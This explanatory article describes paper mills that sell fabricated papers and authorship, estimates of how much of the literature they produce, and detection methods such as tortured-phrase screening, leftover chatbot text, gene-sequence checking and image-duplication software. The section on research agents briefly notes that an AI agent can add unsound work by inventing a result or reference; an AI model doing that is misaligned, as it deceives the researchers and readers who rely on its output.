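# What paper-mill detection teaches about guarding AI-driven science against fabricated literature

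## What is a paper mill, and how much of the scientific literature comes from one?

A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or worthless research papers and sells them, or places in their author lists, to researchers who need publications. *Protection of the human gene research literature* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) traces the phrase to the 1970s, when it meant companies that sold essays and theses to students, now called "essay mills". Scholars have written about the trade in research papers since 2013. The earliest reports came from China, but mills now operate from Russia, India, Iraq, Ukraine and many other countries. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024) describes them as covert organisations. They do hide how they make papers and for whom, but they advertise publicly so that customers can find them.

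### How a paper enters the record

Paper mills depend on the ordinary publishing process. Researchers write a manuscript and submit it to a journal. An editor rejects it or sends it out for peer review, in which a few other researchers in the field, usually unpaid, read it and advise whether to publish it. If the editor accepts the manuscript, the journal publishes it, often charging the authors a fee. The paper then appears in indexes such as Scopus and Web of Science, which are databases of papers from journals their operators select. Other researchers find the paper there and cite it. Universities and ministries count indexed papers and citations when they hire, promote and pay people, which makes a finished paper worth money.

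The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* (2025), written by an editor at the news site Retraction Watch and two computer scientists who hunt for fake publications, puts the world's scientific output at about 119,000 articles and conference papers a week. Reviewers generally assume that the research they are reviewing took place, so they do not look for fraud.

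Ursić, Campbell and Rudan (2026), in *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors*, describe what can happen when a paper mill's manuscript reaches a journal. Most often the editor rejects it. Sometimes it goes to honest reviewers who read it carelessly. Sometimes the authors suggest reviewers, as many journals allow, and the suggested reviewers are mill staff using invented email addresses, who send the unsuspecting editor a favorable report. A mill may also pay or pressure the editor, or send the paper to a journal that exists to publish such work. The editor is complicit only in these last two cases, so a journal with honest editors can still publish mill papers.

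In 2022 a firm in Guangzhou offered to pay Bernhard Sabel, who edited a biomedical journal, for each article he published. The fee was 1,000 US dollars multiplied by the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles, which came to 2,360 dollars for a factor of 2.36. The firm also promised to raise the factor by citing his journal in its other papers. Sabel pretended to be interested. The firm told him that it had 100 full-time employees, more than 300 freelancers and over 100 manuscripts a month, offered friendly reviewers, and sent him a list of 98 papers it had helped to publish. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) prints the exchange and counts at least twelve such approaches to editors.

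A mill can also wait until a journal has accepted a paper before selling places on its author list, so the buyer doesn't risk a rejection. The journal receives only a request to add an author. Ursić and colleagues generally refuse to add a new first or last author after acceptance, and they now print in the paper an explanation of any change to its author list.

### What mills sell, and to whom

Until recently, evidence on prices was scattered and mostly anecdotal. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, collected 18,710 text advertisements that seven mills had posted on the messaging app Telegram or their own websites between March 2020 and April 2026. The mills operated from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The adverts contained 51,812 dated prices. Across all seven mills, the median price was $788 for first authorship (the most valuable place),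 $676 for second and $420 for fifth. Richardson (2026), in *A scientific paper will cost you around $800*, calculated from the medians that buying all five places on a five-author paper would cost around $3,000.

First-author prices varied widely around that median, from 57 to 5,631 dollars. The Indian mill offered no article authorship for more than 200 dollars, while the Russian one listed hundreds of first-author places above 2,500. Richardson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the incomes of each mill's customers. The median also depends heavily on the Russian and Ukrainian businesses, which account for about three quarters of the priced positions in the dataset. The dataset includes no mill from China or Iran, and it doesn't show whether anyone bought the positions on offer. The Russian mill had also noticed that researchers were watching its site and had planted 17,763 fake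 contracts there. The team could remove them because they had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

Besides articles, the Indian mill sold authorship and editorship of textbooks, places on patents, copyright registrations and a "national" award. Other mills sell citations or arrange peer review.

Authorship of a paper is easy to buy. *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that journalists at Novaator, the science desk of the Estonian broadcaster ERR, wrote to seven sellers they had found through Facebook groups and received offers within half an hour, one of them for $800. Sellers also approach potential customers. *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes an unsolicited email that the computer scientist Richard Fateman received in August 2026, offering him co-authorship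 of articles intended for prestigious journals.

Most buyers need publications to meet a requirement for something else, such as a promotion or a degree. Sabel and colleagues note that health authorities in Beijing require hospital physicians to publish a set number of first-author papers in indexed journals before they can be promoted, though these physicians may have neither research training nor time for laboratory work. Elsewhere in China, publication has been a condition of graduation. Many Russian and Chinese universities have paid researchers cash for publishing papers. In India, patents count towards tenure, which is why a mill there sells them. In Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot*, the social work researcher Brian Perron said that for someone in this position, spending a few thousand dollars can look like a reasonable way to get on with life.

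Some of the papers that mills advertise are later published. In March 2024 the Iraqi mill offered author slots, at 350 to 600 dollars, on a paper about solar batteries that it said had already passed revision at *Energy Systems*, a Springer Nature journal. In September the journal published a paper with exactly the advertised title. Journalists at *Nature* checked more than 600 of the adverts, covering around 400 articles, and found 53 published papers with matching titles. Journals had retracted five of the 53, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*.

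Neither number is exact. Mills often change a title before publication to protect the client, so a search by title misses papers. They also copy titles from older, genuine articles, so a match is weak evidence unless the advert appeared before the paper. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (Abalkina, 2021) examined 1,009 offers from one Russian mill and traced 434 papers that probably came from it, with buyers in at least 39 countries. More than 500 offers remained unmatched. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli et al., 2026) has since matched adverts to 2,062 papers in engineering conference proceedings.

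### Retraction, and the people who press for it

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. The paper usually stays online with the notice attached. Journals rarely start the process on their own. Sleuths, usually unpaid people outside the journal, do much of the work by searching published papers for signs of fraud. Many post their findings on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. Retraction Watch reports on the outcomes, and its parent organisation keeps a public database of retractions that most research on the subject uses.

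The Conversation recounts a case that is fairly typical, except that it led to a retraction. Frank Cackowski, a cancer researcher at Wayne State University in Detroit, read a 2018 paper linking a little-known molecule, SNHG1, to chemical reactions he was studying in prostate cancer. He and his colleague Steven Zielske ran a series of experiments and found no such link. Zielske then noticed that two graphs in the paper, supposedly from different cell lines, were identical. He posted his doubts on PubPeer in 2020 and wrote to the editor, and the journal soon retracted the paper for falsified material. Zielske also went through the other papers on SNHG1 and cancer, about 150 of them, and concluded that most looked fake. He wrote to several more journals, got little response and gave up.

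A retraction does not by itself point to a paper mill. Journals also retract papers for honest error and for plagiarism. Mills plagiarise too, but a paper can be entirely original in its wording and still report an experiment that nobody ran. Other retracted papers come from individuals who invent data for their own work. One such person can do great harm but produces a limited number of papers, whereas a mill works in bulk, often from templates of ready-made sentences into which the writer inserts a different gene or disease. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes these templates before applying a classifier to that field. Detection depends on the repeated traces, or fingerprints, that bulk production leaves.

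Predatory journals are a separate business from paper mills. They collect publication fees and skip proper review, so they will print a mill's paper, but also a weak one written in good faith. A mill's customers generally want to publish in an indexed journal with a respectable name instead. A paper with a false author list can still have sound data, if real researchers did the experiment and sold a stranger a place on the list.

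### How much of the literature is it?

Cheng, Yang and Allen (2026), in *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, searched the Retraction Watch database up to 2024 and found 10,409 retracted papers attributed to mills. This is a firm minimum for the number of mill papers, but retraction counts depend on journals' efforts as much as on the amount of fraud. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student in Tallinn who compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science, calls the retraction rate a measure of "cleanup" in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Less than 2% of his cases directly involved authorship misconduct, but he warns against concluding that authorship sales are rare, because they happen in private messages and publishers include in retraction notices only what they can prove.

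Every higher figure is an estimate, and the best known comes from Adam Day, whose London company Clear Skies sells a tool called Papermill Alarm. Day reasons that mills write papers in batches, so the papers resemble one another. According to Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works*, he ran the software over some 48 million papers published since 2000, looking for text that closely resembled known mill products. More than 400,000 papers matched, about 70,000 of them from 2022. That is 1.5 to 2% of all papers published in 2022, and 3% in biology and medicine, according to the *Nature* report excerpted in beSpacific's *How big is science’s fake-paper problem?*. The analysis was unpublished, and resemblance doesn't prove that a paper came from a mill. The method can miss mills whose work nobody has identified yet and flag honest authors with a formulaic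 style. In October 2025 Day still put the share at around one paper in 50.

Another 2% figure in circulation refers to suspect submissions, many of which were never published. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, and the publishers' association STM examined 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers and found that the suspect share ranged from 2% to 46% depending on the journal. Most journals were near the bottom of that range, according to Plagiarism Today's *Paper Mills*, and the share rose sharply at journals where mills had already had papers accepted. The match with Day's 2% is therefore a coincidence, and neither figure supports the other.

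Sabel and colleagues got a much larger number for biomedicine by scoring papers on a few simple features. Their rule flagged 16.3% of a sample of 1,000 papers from 2023. A paper gained a point for each of four features: the corresponding author used a private email address, that author worked at a hospital, the country had many mill retractions, and the institution published little. It lost a point if the institution was very productive, and another if the number of authors was unusual. The rule flagged papers with more than two points for a closer look.

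Estimating how many papers are fake from how many are flagged requires knowing the detector's sensitivity, the share of fake papers it flags, and its specificity, the share of genuine papers it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of fakes among all papers screened. Because genuine papers usually far outnumber fakes, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Sabel's team tested the rule on 400 known fakes and 400 presumably genuine papers. It caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the others. From these rates and the 16.3% of papers flagged, they estimated a base rate of 5.8%, or about 107,800 fake biomedical papers in 2023, some 19 times that year's retractions in the field. By the same calculation, only about one flag in three was correct.

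The 5.8% estimate is fragile because it relies on a false-alarm rate measured on genuine papers from 2000 and 2010. Those years were chosen because mills were rare then, but the authorship of medical research has changed considerably since. An honest physician at a small Indian hospital who writes from a private address gets the rule's maximum score. If the false-alarm rate among papers from 2023 were 14% instead of 11.5%, the estimate would halve to 2.9%, and at 16.3% it would fall to zero.

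The sleuth James Heathers has proposed that one in seven scientific papers is at least partly fake, though he called the exercise "wildly nonsystematic", according to Retraction Watch's *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake*. He averaged 12 earlier studies and counted papers faked for any reason, so his figure is a poor guide to how many come from mills. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* puts the mills' share at 1.5 to 5% of the world's papers, and the evidence supports little more than a low single-digit percentage.

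Such an average is a poor guide to any one subject, because mills concentrate on topics where papers are easy to fabricate and hard to check. A reader of philosophy, for example, may never encounter a mill paper. But Jennifer Byrne, an Australian cancer researcher who investigates fraudulent papers, told The Conversation that mills produced more than half of the papers on noncoding RNA in cancer, a field that includes research on SNHG1. Her estimate is an expert's judgement and not the result of a survey, though Zielske's reading of his 150 papers also suggests that the share is high.

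### Research agents as readers and writers

People read and cite mill papers. In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications linked to one authorship-for-sale network and found 57 cited in policy documents, 12 in clinical guidelines and 480 in patents. People made those citations one at a time. A research agent is an AI system that searches for, reads and summarises scientific papers over many steps, and may also run analyses and write papers. It draws on the same literature as Cackowski did, but it can read hundreds of papers for a single answer, and whoever asked the question may open none of them. If most papers on a topic come from mills, an agent that relies on the weight of published evidence will report what the mills wrote.

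Ursić and colleagues observe that the labour of writing even bad papers once limited how much paper mills could produce, and that language models and large public datasets have removed much of that limit. Perron thinks that mills already leave the drafting to AI and handle getting the papers accepted themselves. An AI agent used honestly can also add unsound work to the literature, without any mill being involved, if it invents a result or a reference and nobody checks.

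The use of AI no longer marks a paper as suspect. Holzwarth, Kobak and colleagues estimate that nearly nine in ten biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing (Wang Fang, 2026, *90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance*). Researchers who do not write in their first language use these tools heavily, often just to translate or correct grammar. Andrew Gray of University College London points out that current detectors cannot tell such a paper from one written entirely by a model.

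## How do tortured phrases and other verbal traces expose fabricated papers?

In 2005, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that writes nonsense computer science papers, and a conference accepted one of them. According to *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010), SCIgen inserts random keywords into ready-made sentences and adds random graphs and references. The result looks like a real paper, but a reader who knows the subject and tries to understand it will find that it makes no sense. The students meant SCIgen as a joke, but some researchers later used it to get publications or citations they needed.

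SCIgen builds its sentences from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for producing text. A rule supplies some fixed words with gaps that other rules fill. One rule, for example, produces a comment on a graph. The figure number varies, but the sentence always includes the claim that the data "proves that four years of hard work were wasted on this project". The grammar can generate any number of papers, but they all draw on the same limited stock of sentences, so a search for the fixed words around a gap will find SCIgen papers on any topic.

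The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website, runs searches of this kind across the published literature. Its *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 257 passages from SCIgen's grammar. The sentence about the wasted years retrieves 68 papers, and "operator error alone cannot account for these results" retrieves 85.

In 2013, Labbé and Labbé found 85 published papers generated by the program SCIgen, according to *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021). In 2014, IEEE and Springer removed more than 120 nonsense papers, Popular Science reports in *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*. Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé searched the whole literature in 2021 and found 262 papers from SCIgen and similar programs. Publishers had not retracted 197 of them, according to *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022). Such papers are rare even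 in computing, where *AI vs. Human* (2023) cites an estimate of about 75 per million papers.

About five in six of the papers the search identified were really generated by SCIgen (a positive predictive value of 83.6%). The search cannot find text from any other kind of generator (*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text*, 2022). Few people seem to use SCIgen now, since the total was just over 280 after more than three further years of searching (Cabanac, *Problematic Paper Screener*, 2025). A fake paper is more likely to get past reviewers if its text makes some sense, and the easiest source of such text is somebody else's paper.

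### How a tortured phrase arises

Publishers check manuscripts with software that looks for strings of words matching earlier publications. Someone who has copied a passage can get past this check by changing enough of the words, and free websites called text spinners do this automatically by substituting synonyms. An ordinary sentence keeps its meaning fairly well, but a scientific term often doesn't, because its meaning depends on those exact words. For instance, a spinner changes "random forest", a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to "arbitrary timberland", and the phrase stays in the submitted manuscript if nobody reads the result.

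*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave these garbled terms their name. Its examples include "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "flag to clamor" for signal to noise and "leftover vitality" for remaining energy. Medical papers have since supplied "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure. When the team entered correct terms into the paraphrasing tool Spinbot, it returned the tortured phrases they had found in print. The output changed from one run to the next, so a single term can produce several tortured phrases. For example, "artificial intelligence" also became "man-made brainpower" and "computerized reasoning".

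The team at first suspected language models of producing tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* (2026) reports that Cabanac later tried to reproduce the phrases with such models and could not. The publisher Sage made the same mistake in October 2025, when it blamed a language model in a retraction notice for phrases such as "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance". Sage corrected the notice; the retracted paper had appeared in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

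A tortured phrase can sometimes help readers find the plagiarized source. *Tortured phrases*, a 2022 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses a Springer Nature book chapter on predicting Parkinson's disease that describes human walking as motion achieved through "facilitated appendage development". In the comments, Magazinov identified the source as a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and Stephen Hayes, which has "coordinated limb movement" in the same place. The chapter's opening paragraph follows theirs sentence by sentence.

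Rewriting software also mishandles abbreviations. One paper had "pinnacle flag to clamor proportion (PSNR)", although PSNR stands for "peak signal-to-noise ratio". Another expanded CNN as "Cable News Network" instead of "convolutional neural network". That second paper also contained a rewritten abstract from a study of Turkish tweets, with all five accuracy figures unchanged to the second decimal place.

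### From thirty phrases to the Problematic Paper Screener

The team started with 30 phrases, some found by chance and others by following one suspicious paper to the next. On 25 May 2021 they searched for them in Dimensions, a database that indexes the full text of papers. The Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its records were also odd, with the median time from submission to acceptance falling from 108 days in early 2020 to 25 days in early 2021. The team estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles. Nobody had commented on PubPeer about any of the 1,078 papers they examined.

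They also ran the abstracts of 389 quickly accepted papers through a detector of AI-written text. On a scale from 0 to 1, 81% scored above 0.9, compared with 3% of a large sample of Elsevier abstracts from the same year. But so did 36% of abstracts from a Chinese journal after the team ran them through Google Translate, and 20% of well-written English abstracts after translation into Chinese and back. A plainly garbled passage about football robots scored only 0.015. A tortured phrase is better evidence than such a score because an editor can judge whether the phrase is wrong.

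*The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes a tool that regularly searches the literature for tortured phrases. The team keeps a list of these phrases, each paired with the term a reader would expect. The Screener searches for them in the Dimensions database and publishes a list of the papers it finds. A person then opens each paper, decides whether the flag is justified, and can post the finding on PubPeer. Anyone may propose new phrases. In October 2021 the list held 276 phrases, which had identified 1,694 papers. Including computer-generated papers, the Screener then listed 2,088 suspects, of which people had confirmed 744 and not yet assessed the other 1,344.

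By May 2025 the list had grown to more than 7,000 phrases, which the Screener ran against about 130 million papers, and by February 2026 the list had passed 8,000. The Screener's other detectors look for problems such as citations of retracted work. In October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers for tortured phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). One of them had "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" in place of smart grids and smart homes.

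### How many phrases make a case?

Some tortured phrases are legitimate terms in other contexts. "Brain organization" is a garbled form of "neural network" in a computing paper but an ordinary subject in neuroscience, and a search for it returns 25,353 papers. *Corvus corone* is on the list as a probable corruption of "crow search algorithm", an optimisation method. It is also the Latin name of the carrion crow, and a search for it returns 4,621 papers.

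To narrow a query, the team can require that a paper contain both the garbled and the correct term, such as "profound learning" and "deep learning", or exclude a known innocent phrase. It can also search for a set of words within five words of one another, which catches variants of a phrase. Administrators add the suggestions that seem least likely to cause false alarms, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

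The main safeguard is to count phrases, because a single awkward one may be a coincidence or a sign of difficulty with English, as Cabanac told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The retracted paper covered in the site's *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases* had 25. In 2022, when the list held 550 phrases, the team's threshold was two in one paper. On reassessment, at least 98% of the papers that met it proved to be plagiarised, according to *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022). By that measure, there were 416 cases among papers published in 2018, 638 in 2019, 1,135 in 2020 and more than 1,500 in 2021. The last figure is fewer than three in every 10,000 papers published that year. The increase may be partly an artefact, since the team began collecting phrases in 2021 from papers that were recent at the time.

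The 98% figure shouldn't be applied to the current list, which is about fifteen times longer and gives a legitimate paper many more chances to match by accident. The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* has therefore raised its threshold, and now shows papers with at least five phrases, or with one that is obviously wrong, such as "sign to clamor". These make up 3% of all papers with any match. Nearly 19,000 papers had five or more phrases in January 2025, so the number with at least one is probably several hundred thousand.

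Cabanac and colleagues thought it unlikely in 2021 that weak English explained tortured phrases, because researchers who cite papers that use the standard term have no reason to switch to a garbled one. Magazinov wrote in the Language Log discussion that he knew of only one paper where the Screener had found real errors of terminology because its authors were not native speakers. The rest of that paper read coherently. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that authors who defend their tortured phrases often call them a matter of regional style. Some add that the substitutions help in "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature", which comes close to admitting the purpose of a spinner.

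People still need to check matches, because a blameless paper can contain tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), which discusses questionable papers in data visualisation, quotes so many that its author expected the Screener to flag it.

Matches can also be wrong for technical reasons. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (2025), Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues tested an alternative that doesn't need Dimensions. They turned the Screener's list into regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches directly against a file's text, and ran them on articles that Hindawi published between 2020 and 2022. The patterns flagged 2,455 articles and the Screener flagged 3,400, with 1,948 flagged by both. With duplicates and articles missing from the files excluded, the two methods agreed on 58% of the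 articles that either had flagged.

The team then checked the top 200 results by hand. In 100 of them, both methods had correctly found a listed phrase. Another 48 were false alarms, which the team traced to faulty queries and to the way Dimensions indexes special characters and figures. The patterns had missed the remaining 52, partly because they skipped figures, tables and references, where tortured phrases also occur. The 200 results were not a random sample, so they don't give a general error rate. The test measured only how well each method finds listed phrases, not whether the papers containing them were fraudulent.

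### Words left behind by chatbots

Authors who paste text from a chatbot sometimes copy too much. "Regenerate response", once the label on a ChatGPT button, has appeared in the middle of published papers. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, searched Google Scholar for such leftovers, including "as an AI language model" and "certainly, here are". He read each result and discarded those where the context justified the wording, such as papers about chatbots. His first 500 cases were 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. In 55% of them the chatbot referred to itself as "I" or "my", 49% mentioned the date at which its knowledge ended, and 32% contained "certainly, here" or a similar phrase.

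About a fifth of the cases came from major publishers. One article on lithium batteries opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", and the journal eventually retracted it. Another, on a possible treatment for COVID-19, still mentioned the chatbot's "last knowledge update" after the journal had issued a correction. In 6.8% of the cases, the stated publication date was earlier than 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so at least some of these journals had probably backdated their articles.

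These phrases are strong evidence that someone pasted in chatbot text and that neither the authors nor the journal read it properly, but they are weaker evidence of fabrication. An author can do a real experiment and then have a chatbot write the introduction, which breaks most publishers' rules if undeclared but does not make the data false. Glynn thinks his cases are probably a small fraction of all undeclared use. The Screener, which searches for the same kind of phrases, had found just over 70 such papers by January 2025, and Cabanac called them "the tip of the tip of the iceberg".

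"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a subtler trace because it sounds like a real technique, though no such technique exists. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, calls the term a "digital fossil" and reports that publishers have handled papers containing it differently. Some retracted them, while Elsevier at first defended the term and later issued a correction.

### Gene sequences that do not match their labels

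Papers on human genes also contain sequences that readers rarely check, strings of letters such as A, C, G and T that specify short pieces of DNA or RNA. In a gene knockdown experiment, researchers use a short RNA to suppress one gene and compare the cells with others given a control RNA that should match no human gene. They measure the gene's activity with primers, pairs of short DNA pieces that mark the stretch to be copied. Nobody can tell by eye which gene a sequence belongs to, but a computer can look it up in a database. If the paper names the wrong gene for a sequence, the experiment cannot have worked as described.

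Cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and Labbé checked the sequences in 48 strikingly similar knockdown papers by hand and found wrongly identified ones in 38. Some papers used the same RNA both to suppress a gene and as the inactive control, yet reported different results for the two uses.

*Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (Labbé, Grima and colleagues, 2019) describes a program, Seek & Blastn, that speeds up the checking of nucleotide sequences. It extracts each sequence from a paper, along with the nearby words that state whether the sequence should target a gene. It then runs blastn, a standard tool that compares a sequence with known genes, and flags any contradiction for a person to verify.

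The program flagged 39 errors in the original 48 papers, which the team had also used to improve it, and 38 of those flags were correct. In a wider set of 155 papers, only 31 of 79 flags were correct. The program's accuracy on the sequences it extracted properly fell only slightly, from 96.4% to 92.7%, but errors were much rarer in the wider set, so false alarms made up a larger share of the flags.

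In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) applied the program to more than 11,700 papers. It flagged 3,423, and manual checks confirmed errors in 712 of those, about one in five. In the cancer journal *Oncology Reports*, between 8.3% and 12.6% of each year's original articles from 2014 to 2018 had at least one wrong sequence. By March 2021, the 712 papers had received 17,183 citations, and journals had retracted 11 of the papers.

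Manual checking reliably confirms that an error exists, but the error may be honest. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the right gene in another species, usually rat or mouse, and a careless researcher could easily copy the wrong entry from a list. But of 75 knockdown papers with errors, 31 used the same supposedly inactive control RNA or a close variant of it, although it actually targets a gene called TPD52L2. Researchers making independent mistakes would be unlikely to pick the same one. A shared template would produce this pattern, but so would laboratories copying a control sequence from one another's papers.

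### Papers without a trace

Each of these traces survives only if several people miss it, starting with whoever prepared the manuscript. A proofreader who changes "arbitrary timberland" back to "random forest" removes the evidence but leaves the stolen text in place. As far as Cabanac knows, language models paraphrase without altering fixed technical terms.

Nobody knows what share of fake papers the phrase search catches, because measuring it would require a large, representative set of fake papers identified by some other means. The list of phrases is certainly incomplete. The Parkinson's chapter contained 22 listed phrases, but it also contained two that were not yet listed, "various sclerosis" for multiple sclerosis and "blunder pace" for error rate. The search would have missed a paper whose only tortured phrases were those two. The comparison with regular expressions cannot reveal such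 gaps, since both methods relied on the same list.

By a rough estimate, the search finds very little of what mills produce. If mills wrote 2% of the nearly 6 million papers published in 2021, in line with Adam Day's estimate for 2022, they wrote almost 120,000. The 1,500 or so papers with two tortured phrases would be just over 1% of that total, even if mills wrote them all. On those assumptions, finding no tortured phrases in a 2021 paper would lower the chance that it came from a mill only from 2% to about 1.98%.

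## How are reused, altered and AI-generated images found?

Software that rewrites text does not change images, so a paper whose text looks original may still contain a copied image. Most work on such images concerns biomedicine. According to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024), journals retracted 6,046 biomedical papers over problem images from 2010 to May 2024, 1,376 of them attributed to paper mills. They retracted 524 physics papers for the same reason, only one of them attributed to a mill.

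### What the images show

A western blot is a test for a particular protein. Researchers load each sample, for instance treated and untreated cells, into its own lane of a gel, and an electric current separates the proteins by molecular weight. They then transfer the proteins to a membrane and add an antibody that sticks to the target protein, which shows up as a dark horizontal band. A darker band can mean that the sample contains more of the protein or that its lane received more material. To rule out uneven loading, researchers usually also show a "loading control", a protein such as beta-actin that should be equally plentiful in every sample.

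A microscopy panel is a photograph of cells or tissue, which are often stained or fluorescently labelled. Papers typically print several panels side by side, one for each treatment.

A blot often takes several days and may not give the result the authors wanted. The published image is usually a narrow strip of grey smudges that looks much like a strip from any other experiment, and readers can identify the protein only from the label. A mill with a few dozen strips can therefore relabel them to support almost any claim about any gene. It can do the same with microscope images of stained cells.

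### How common is reuse?

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers by eye. The papers all contained the term "Western blot" and appeared in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. The team found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers (3.8%).

Bik and colleagues classified each of the 782 papers by its most serious problem. In 29%, the same picture appeared twice under different labels. Often one beta-actin strip was used for several experiments, which can happen by mistake when someone assembles a figure. In 46%, two pictures overlapped but one was shifted, rotated or mirrored, which is harder to do by accident. The other 25% had alterations inside a picture, such as a band or group of cells copied to another spot. Bik and colleagues did not count visible joins between lanes, or patches that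 only hid a smudge, because these don't necessarily misrepresent the result.

The rate was below 2% until 2002, rose to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%. It also varied by journal, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected images before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*.

The closest recent comparison comes from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which ran the commercial program Imagetwin on accepted manuscripts at its 15 journals for a year from March 2023. In *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report duplications in 248 manuscripts, a rate they give as 3.9%, and conclude that the rate has not risen since the 2016 survey. But they divided by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, although Imagetwin screened only 2,627,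 and the rate among those was 9.4%. The 3.9% therefore doesn't support their conclusion, though duplication may still be no more common than it was, since software finds copies that people overlook.

Problem images are much more common in some fields. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for brain injury after subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, although no treatment works in patients. This made the team suspicious, so they checked the papers instead and found 243 of 608 (40%) to be problematic, nearly all because of their images. Because they investigated a field that already looked suspicious, the 40% is weak evidence about biomedicine as a whole. Other surveys they cite found problem images in 6% of the papers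 checked in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 19% of animal studies of depression and more than 25% of a sample from the journal *Bioengineered*.

The kind of reuse differs too. At ASM, only about one duplication in twenty involved an image from an earlier article, and most had ordinary explanations, such as mislabelled folders or a placeholder that nobody had replaced. Among the haemorrhage papers, 133 had an image that overlapped with one in a different paper. A business that makes many papers from one stock of pictures would produce this pattern, and a reviewer who sees only one manuscript has almost no chance of noticing it.

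### How software finds a match

Commercial tools are proprietary, but published systems show roughly how the search works. The program first extracts the figures from a PDF and cuts them into panels. Cardenuto and colleagues trained a model on 3,836 figures to locate five types of panel, including blots, microscope images and body scans. Their program ignores lettering and schematic diagrams, which look alike even in honest papers and would produce false matches.

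Next, the program turns each panel into numbers. One common method picks out small distinctive spots, such as a corner or the edge of a stain, and records the pattern of light and dark around each. It measures that pattern relative to the spot's own size and direction, so the numbers barely change if someone rotates or enlarges the picture. Cropping removes some spots but leaves the others intact. Mirroring changes the pattern, so a program may also have to compare a flipped copy. Cardenuto and colleagues instead use a neural network that produces a single description of the whole panel, which changes little under all these operations.

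The program then looks for similar descriptions elsewhere in the paper and in a large database of published images, such as Imagetwin's, which held about 75 million by late 2024. If the method uses spots, it can also check whether a single combination of shift, rotation and scaling maps many spots in one image onto their matches in the other, as happens with real copies but not with chance resemblances. *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse* (2020) adds a way to estimate how much confidence a match deserves, based on how such features are distributed across a large open-access collection. This lets investigators discard trivial matches and gives an accused author something more concrete to dispute than an investigator's impression.

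Finally, a person has to check the matches. At ASM, an image specialist inspects each one and then subtracts one picture from the other in Photoshop, which turns identical areas black. If this confirms the match, the ethics staff write to the authors. A case took about 14 emails on average.

There are few independent tests of these tools. The British biologist Sholto David searched the journal *Toxicology Reports* by eye and then with Imagetwin for his preprint, *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023). Of 715 papers with relevant images, 115 (16%) had inappropriate duplications, and he found 41 of these only with the software. Imagetwin also found almost all of those he had spotted by eye, according to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023), though that article puts these at 63, while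 the preprint's figures imply 74. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, object that one person judged both rounds. As with the phrase search, the tool's sensitivity remains unknown, because David and the software may both have missed some duplications.

Aquarius and colleagues found some duplications by eye that Imagetwin had not flagged. They also warn that scanning a whole PDF can give a different result from scanning one high-resolution figure. If an author photographs two separate areas of one tissue sample and presents the images as coming from two animals, the images have no shared pixels to match.

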